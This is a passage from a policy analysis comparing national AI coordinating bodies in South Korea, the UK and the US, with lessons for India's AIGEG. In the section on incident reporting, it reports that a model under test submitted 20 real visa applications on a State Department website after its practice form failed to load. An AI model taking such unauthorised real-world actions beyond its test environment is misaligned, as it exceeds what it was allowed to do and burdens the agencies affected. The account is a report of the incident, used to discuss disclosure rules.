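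### South Korea's presidential committee

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its duties for companies are more specific than the general duty to cooperate in Japan's law, and it provides for fines. It also gives a legal basis to the National AI Strategy Committee, which sits under the president.

The committee has already changed once with the presidency. President Yoon Suk-yeol chaired an earlier version with 30 private experts and 10 members of ministerial rank, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force*. In September 2025, the government of his successor, Lee Jae Myung, replaced it by presidential decree. The old members' terms ended, but the support staff and budget carried over, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735*. The new committee therefore started with its own staff,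 which India's AIGEG lacks.

Lee chairs the committee, which has at least one full-time vice-chair, 13 ministers and ministry officials, and many other members. MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025) describes it as the highest body for reviewing, coordinating and deciding AI policy. The current version of the Act, listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), has separate articles on the committee's functions, its subcommittees, and excluding members with a conflict of interest. MeitY's memorandum for the TPEC has no rule on conflicts of interest.

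According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, the committee completed an action plan with 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations in February 2026. The plan gives ministries a lot of work, perhaps too much for a committee that had met in full only twice by then.

#### The ministry enforces the law

The committee sets policy, but the Ministry of Science and ICT applies the Act to companies. The ministry wrote the detailed rules, helps decide which systems count as "high-impact", and can investigate and fine companies. The Act also provides for an AI Safety Institute to research risks. The government opened the institute in November 2024, before the law passed. A planned AI Policy Center did not yet exist in July 2026.

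High-impact uses include loan assessments, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The vendor of the flawed credit model would therefore have to publish how it manages risks and protects users, along with contact details for the person in charge. If the vendor refused a correction order, the ministry could fine it. Refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a required Korean representative are also offences, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026).

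The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A vendor with four banks as customers could pay that and stay in business. The government has also suspended fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, as Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, so enforcement will begin in late January 2027 at the earliest.

#### Too strict and too weak

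Companies complain that they cannot tell whether the law covers them. Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University, told Financial News (2026), "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation", and gave the definition of high-impact AI as the main example. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, also called for narrower definitions. In a survey of 101 Korean AI startups in December 2025, 98% did not feel ready to comply.

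Other critics think the law does too little. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, called its regulatory side largely symbolic. He pointed out that special safety duties start at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. He added that under the draft rules, a company using someone else's AI need not take separate measures if the developer has met its obligations. The four lenders in the credit example might then have no duties of their own. Min also saw the government's addition of "Strategy" to the committee's name as a move from oversight towards economic growth.

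The name is weak evidence, but the fines and thresholds support his view. Both complaints can be true, because a startup can spend a lot on lawyers to find out whether an unclear duty applies, even if breaking it would cost little.

The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but promised flexible enforcement, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. It also set up a support desk for companies. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, said, "We’re approaching this from the most basic level of global consensus," in Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. His argument answers the charge that Korea is overreaching, but it does not help people harmed by an AI system during the grace period. The ministry has not committed to ending that period in January 2027.

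### One line for 477 bills

In about 29 months, South Korea's current National Assembly received 477 bills that mention AI, compared with 170 in the previous assembly's full four years. That is more than four times as many per month. The bills cover medicine, defence, manufacturing, education and other fields, so different ministries could easily end up with rules that contradict each other or the AI Basic Act.

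On 6 November 2026, the committee adopted a framework under which all ministries should treat the Basic Act as the centre of AI legislation and consider amending it or another existing law before proposing a new one. The framework also calls for filling legal gaps in defence, making rules more predictable for companies and responding at once when AI causes harm, according to *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews.

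This is useful work that no single ministry could have done. If the health ministry drafted a bill on diagnostic AI with its own definition of "high-impact", officials elsewhere could now point to a text the government had already adopted. India could use something similar, because MeitY is planning an AI law while another department works on copyright and AI. However, the framework does not bind the National Assembly, whose members can still introduce any bill they like. After a month, it is also too early to know whether any ministry has changed a draft because of it.

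The president did not lead the meeting. Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair, did, in front of about 60 people.

### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who chairs? | The prime minister | The president, though the vice-chair can lead meetings |
| What is the legal basis? | The AI law of 2025 | The AI Basic Act and a presidential decree |
| What can it order, and whom? | It can ask public bodies for information and drafts a plan that the cabinet adopts. It cannot penalise companies. | It decides policy for ministries. The science ministry investigates and fines companies, but not during the grace period. |
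| Do regulators have seats? | Only ministers are members. Independent commissions, such as the one for data protection, have no seat of their own. | The government's members are ministers and ministry officials, including those of the science ministry, which enforces the Act. |
| How does it choose experts? | The government names academics and executives to a separate panel and publishes papers that they submit. | Outside experts sit on the committee itself, under rules on conflicts of interest. |

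South Korea's mix of officials and outsiders resembles the January 2025 draft for India, which would have let academics and industry experts join the coordinating body. A full meeting in South Korea includes dozens of people, too many to negotiate a text easily, so ministries presumably bargain beforehand and bring the text to the meeting for approval.

### Does a head of government make ministries comply?

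The argument for having the head of government chair such a group is that a prime minister or president can instruct every ministry and replace a minister who refuses. Vaishnaw, who chairs the AIGEG, has authority only over his own ministries.

Japan offers some support for this. Takaichi gave instructions on 1 October 2026, and three weeks later the ministers reported their progress in front of outside experts. But reporting progress is easy, and ministries everywhere are good at producing plans, so the Japanese plans due at the end of the year will be weak evidence of whether ministries are willing to give up a rule.

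The evidence from inside the Japanese system is less encouraging. In October, Akiko Murakami, who heads the AI Safety Institute, submitted a paper to the expert panel asking for the body in command across ministries to have effective authority. By then, the prime minister had chaired the headquarters for 13 months. Someone in Murakami's position has little reason to ask for this in a public document if ministries are already complying. Together with Nakamuro's account of the blocked trials, the request suggests that the prime minister's chairmanship had not settled who decides when ministries disagree.

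South Korea comes closer to a test, because for several months in 2026 the president chaired the committee but the people who did its daily work had left. Ha Jung-woo, then the president's senior secretary for AI, and Lim Moon-young, the committee's vice-chair, left in April and May to run in by-elections. Their posts stayed empty until the president's office named successors on 30 August. In the meantime, the science ministry took on much of the work of coordinating and carrying out policy, according to *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대* (장, 2026), an article in ZDNet Korea. The committee held no full meeting between February and November.

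So having a president at its head was not enough to keep the committee working. This is only one case, and nationwide local elections in June would have distracted any government. But the result is unsurprising, because a president has perhaps an hour for AI in a busy month, and someone else has to coordinate the ministries day to day. When nobody does, the work goes back to the ministry that knows the subject best, which in India would be MeitY.

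Doubts about coordination remain after the new appointments. The president's office is supposed to settle priorities between ministries, while the committee develops long-term strategy with companies and researchers and the science ministry runs the programmes. People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the three bodies could end up reviewing the same projects and adding steps to each decision. Ha, who returned as vice-chair, said the government would now concentrate on execution, as Jie (2026) reported in *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*. The legislative framework is the first substantial result of his term.

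This weakens but does not refute the argument for an Indian council under the prime minister, because the council's value would depend on who did the work between meetings. A full-time vice-chair with a staff and access to the prime minister would probably achieve more than only replacing Vaishnaw as chair. Naming ministers and setting dates, as Kihara did in October, would also help, and Vaishnaw could propose this at the AIGEG's next meeting.

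Even a council under the prime minister would have no control over statutory regulators such as the RBI. In Japan and South Korea, too, the chair has authority over ministers and their departments, which affects companies only when a department has a law to apply.

Better evidence may soon come from both countries. South Korea's action plan has 99 tasks, and a public list of which ministries had finished theirs would show how far the president's authority reaches. Japan's working group is due to choose its indicators by March 2027. One possible indicator already has a baseline. In a July 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers, 25.6% of those in public administration said their workplace had introduced generative AI or was trying it out, compared with 46.8% in information and communications. Japan's AI law requires the government to promote the use of AI in its own offices, so repeating the survey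 would show whether those offices had responded.

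## The United Kingdom and the United States: coordination by executive decision

Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States has a comprehensive national AI law, so they resemble India more than the EU, Japan or South Korea do. A British prime minister or an American president can create a coordinating body within days, much as MeitY did with its office memoranda, and a successor can abolish it just as quickly. The United States has already created one such body, which no longer exists, so there is some evidence of what these bodies achieve and how long they last.

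### British regulators and their forum

In 2023, the British government set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. It left existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already had. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers lenders, for example, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology coordinates this work. It looks for risks that no single regulator covers and helps regulators interpret the principles, but it cannot make the FCA adopt a rule. In early 2024, the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI within about three months, and they did. The AIGEG could make the same request of Indian regulators with a few letters. The replies would show which of them had a plan, and they could answer without giving up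 any independence.

Four British regulators also coordinate without a minister. The FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office, the communications regulator and the competition authority run the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has no legal powers of its own. They publish a joint work plan, and in a pilot that began in 2024 they gave companies a single informal answer to questions that involved more than one regulator. Once India's Data Protection Board has members, a similar service could help an Indian lender facing both the RBI's demand for data and the Board's limits on it.

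Britain would still struggle with the flawed credit model from the earlier example. The FCA could act against the four lenders, because its rules require firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, but the software vendor would be harder to reach. Since 2025, British financial regulators have had powers over outside suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system, but a vendor with four customers is probably too small to qualify. An Indian law could create similar powers with a lower threshold for designation.

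### A technical adviser with access to the prime minister

The AI Security Institute, part of the technology department, tests advanced models and advises the government but does not regulate anyone. On 29 November 2026, it sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the risks of advanced AI, and he read passages from it to MPs the next day. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that how far this will go is "highly uncertain". It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

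The government published the letter that afternoon. A similar warning from the TPEC would reach the AIGEG only through MeitY.

In the British case, Burnham chose to publish the letter, and its message supported what he wanted to say about international rules. A prime minister who disliked the advice could have kept it private. The EU's rule that the secretariat must normally publish the expert panel's opinions gives better protection, because it also covers advice that is unwelcome in government.

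### Burnham's Cabinet committee

Burnham told the same MPs that he would create and chair a Cabinet committee on AI. It is meant to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement does not name the other members or describe the committee's powers. Like the AIGEG, the committee has to promote AI and contain its risks.

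By British convention, a Cabinet committee's decisions have the same authority as those of the full Cabinet, so ministers have to support them or resign. The committee could therefore settle a dispute between the technology department and the Treasury, whereas the AIGEG would have to refer such a dispute upwards. Cabinet Office officials normally prepare these committees' papers and record their decisions.

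India also has Cabinet committees, which its prime minister can create or change without a new law. The government could choose one to hear disputes that the AIGEG cannot settle. This would be a smaller change than creating the Supreme AI Council that the retired civil servant from Punjab proposed.

Burnham's other announcements that day show that a prime minister can direct government departments on his own authority but needs legislation to bind companies. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools, he ordered an investigation and asked for a review of every department's cyber defences. He needs Parliament to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to require data centres, managed IT providers and essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, compared with the six hours that CERT-In allows. The bill does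 not clearly cover government services such as the one attacked, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

Burnham asked the companies that build the most advanced models to be transparent and offered them independent testing by the AI Security Institute, but they can still refuse.

### Two institutes with very different resources

The AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In 2024, the Indian government approved 10,372 crore rupees over five years for its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. It set aside 20.46 crore of that, or about 0.2%, for "safe and trusted AI", the part of the programme that includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute. That is about £2 million, roughly a fiftieth of the British taskforce's initial funding.

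| | AI Security Institute (UK) | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | A central office that works with outside institutions, so a headcount would be hard to compare |
| Money | £100 million at the start; part of a further £500 million in the latest Budget | Part of about £2 million over five years, in the original plan |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers, including tests before release | No legal right of access; it can test models that are already public |

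The £500 million pays for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the institute, and the Prime Minister's Office did not say how it would divide the money. India may also have raised its spending since 2024. Even a large correction for both would leave a wide gap in spending between the two countries. Lower salaries reduce India's staff costs, but a test that needs thousands of hours on advanced chips costs about as much in Chennai as in London.

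India does not have to match this spending, because it can leave some tests to others. Burnham said he was opening the AI Security Institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. If Britain shared its results on whether a new model could help attack a hospital network, the IndiaAI Safety Institute could spend its money on questions British testers are unlikely to ask, such as whether a medical chatbot gives safe answers in Tamil.

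This would leave India dependent on access that companies grant voluntarily to another government. A developer could stop cooperating with the UK government, or agree to the tests only if the government did not share the results.

### The White House AI Council

President Joe Biden created the White House AI Council on 30 October 2023 through an executive order, a written instruction from the president to the federal government. His deputy chief of staff for policy chaired the council, and most of the cabinet had seats. The council had to make sure agencies carried out AI policy on time, including the order's more than 100 requirements. The chair could invite independent regulators to attend.

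A second council dealt with the government's own use of AI. Its chair was the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, and its vice-chair was the head of the White House science office. The order, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, also required OMB to have each agency appoint a chief AI officer. Agencies had good reason to cooperate with the office that reviewed their budgets. India's Empowered Technology Group gets its influence in a similar way.

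Biden was more careful with independent regulators. His order gave his own departments deadlines but only "encouraged" the Federal Communications Commission "to consider" how AI will affect communications networks. Even a president who wanted quick action on AI had to persuade a regulator, as the AIGEG would have to persuade the RBI.

### A perfect score on a narrow test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked whether agencies had met 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements, all due by the end of March 2024. Agencies had fully carried out all 13, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

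The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a government can set up all its committees on time without making any AI system safer. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says Some Requirements Under Trustworthy AI EO Have Been Achieved* lists creating the AI Council itself among the completed tasks, along with convening OMB's council and a task force on hiring. The auditors also chose requirements with clear expectations and early deadlines, which made up at most 13% of the total.

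The audit is still useful evidence that an executive decision can get departments to act. Biden's order assigned each of these tasks to a specific office and set a deadline, so auditors could check whether the office had finished. They would have trouble doing the same for the AIGEG, because MeitY gave it nine tasks and no deadlines. MeitY could add a date and a responsible ministry to each task with one more memorandum.

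The AI Council's contribution is harder to judge. Agencies may have met the deadlines because the president had signed the order or because OMB was monitoring them, and GAO did not test what would have happened without the council.

### What survived when Trump revoked the order

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, so the AI Council lost its legal basis after less than 15 months. Three days later, Trump signed an order directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records.

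The council of chief AI officers fared better. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed making it the "primary venue" for coordinating agencies' adoption of AI, MeriTalk reported. OMB replaced its guidance with two new memoranda on using and buying AI, according to GAO. Trump wanted agencies to use more AI, so he needed someone in each agency to be in charge of it. He had no similar need for a high-level council that Biden had created to carry out his own policy.

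The White House science office led the work on the action plan and took charge of overseeing it, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The January 2026 white paper gave India's PSA a similar role. Congress created the American office by statute in 1976, so revoking an order on AI could not abolish it, but the PSA's office has no such protection.

Many of the duties survived as well. In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 AI requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it. Some come from Acts of Congress, which a president cannot revoke. GAO also found ten oversight and advisory groups in the executive branch, according to ExecutiveGov's *New GAO Report Identifies 94 AI Requirements for Federal Agencies*. The existence of so many groups suggests that governments find it easier to add a coordinating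 group than to decide which existing group should lead.

Executive orders also have limited reach outside the federal government. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force as part of a push to replace differing state laws with one national standard, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Trump could have federal lawyers challenge state laws in court but could not repeal those laws himself.

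### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn 2026, the White House wanted a high-level coordinating body again. On 29 September, it presented a new executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with these companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI.

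It has four leaders, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026):

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office

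*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is meant to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It must also consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

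The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that when Trump announced the task force, he did not say what powers it would have. The task force adopted a charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

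Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". Michael will design a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will write a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The AIGEG announced no comparable division of work in its first seven months.

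#### A duty to report without a known penalty

In the first case, Anthropic was testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

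The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. But the day after the first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training. The task force has not said what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

The group's members could probably find a way to threaten a company, because their own offices have powers that the group does not. The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, and the Pentagon can stop buying from one that hides failures. These threats work best on companies that sell to the government or have made public promises about safety.

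#### Companies that write their own rules

The task force plans to let industry lead on safety. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects six large AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation to write standards for its members. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he supports the idea but argues that nobody will trust the six if they alone define safety. He wants the organisation to include banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could object in public or complain to a government overseer.

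His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers and which Clayton oversaw when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. But federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join that authority, and the commission can overrule it, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary organisation if it found the standards too expensive. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether it needs new legislation or executive action to back up the scheme.

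The same question arises in India if Vaishnaw wants industry to regulate itself. The TPEC could easily adopt Nguyen's proposal to let outsiders object publicly.

### Answers to the five questions

| Question | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who chairs? | The prime minister chairs the new Cabinet committee. | The director of national intelligence chairs the task force. |
| What is the legal basis? | A decision of the prime minister | A decision of the president |
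| What can it order, and whom? | By convention, its decisions bind ministers. It cannot give orders to companies or independent regulators. | It has no published powers over companies, though its members can use those of their own offices. |
| Do regulators have seats? | The government has not announced any. Four regulators coordinate in their own forum. | The FTC's chairman is one of the four leaders. |
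| How does it choose experts? | The government employs the AI Security Institute's staff, who advise the prime minister. | The president appoints the science advisers who will write the risk report. |

### How long such bodies last

The White House AI Council, which had no statute, did not survive a change of government, but the UK's AI Security Institute, which also has none, did. It began under a Conservative government in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, changing only its name and some of its priorities. By then it had staff, money and working relationships with developers, all of which the new government would have had to rebuild if it had closed the institute and started again.

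Each president chooses the members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Presidents of both parties have re-established the council since 1990, usually with new members, and the current version rests on an order that Trump signed in January 2025, as The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) records.

A coordinating body therefore seems to last if the next leader has a use for it. The council of chief AI officers lasted because agencies still had to buy and manage AI systems, whoever was president. The AI Council had mainly been a way for Biden's staff to push his programme, which Trump had campaigned against.

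The AIGEG would probably fail the test today, because no ministry is known to depend on anything it has produced. Other parts of the government would have a reason to defend it if it produced a list of AI uses that ministries consult before spending money, or a single incident form that the RBI and CERT-In both accept.
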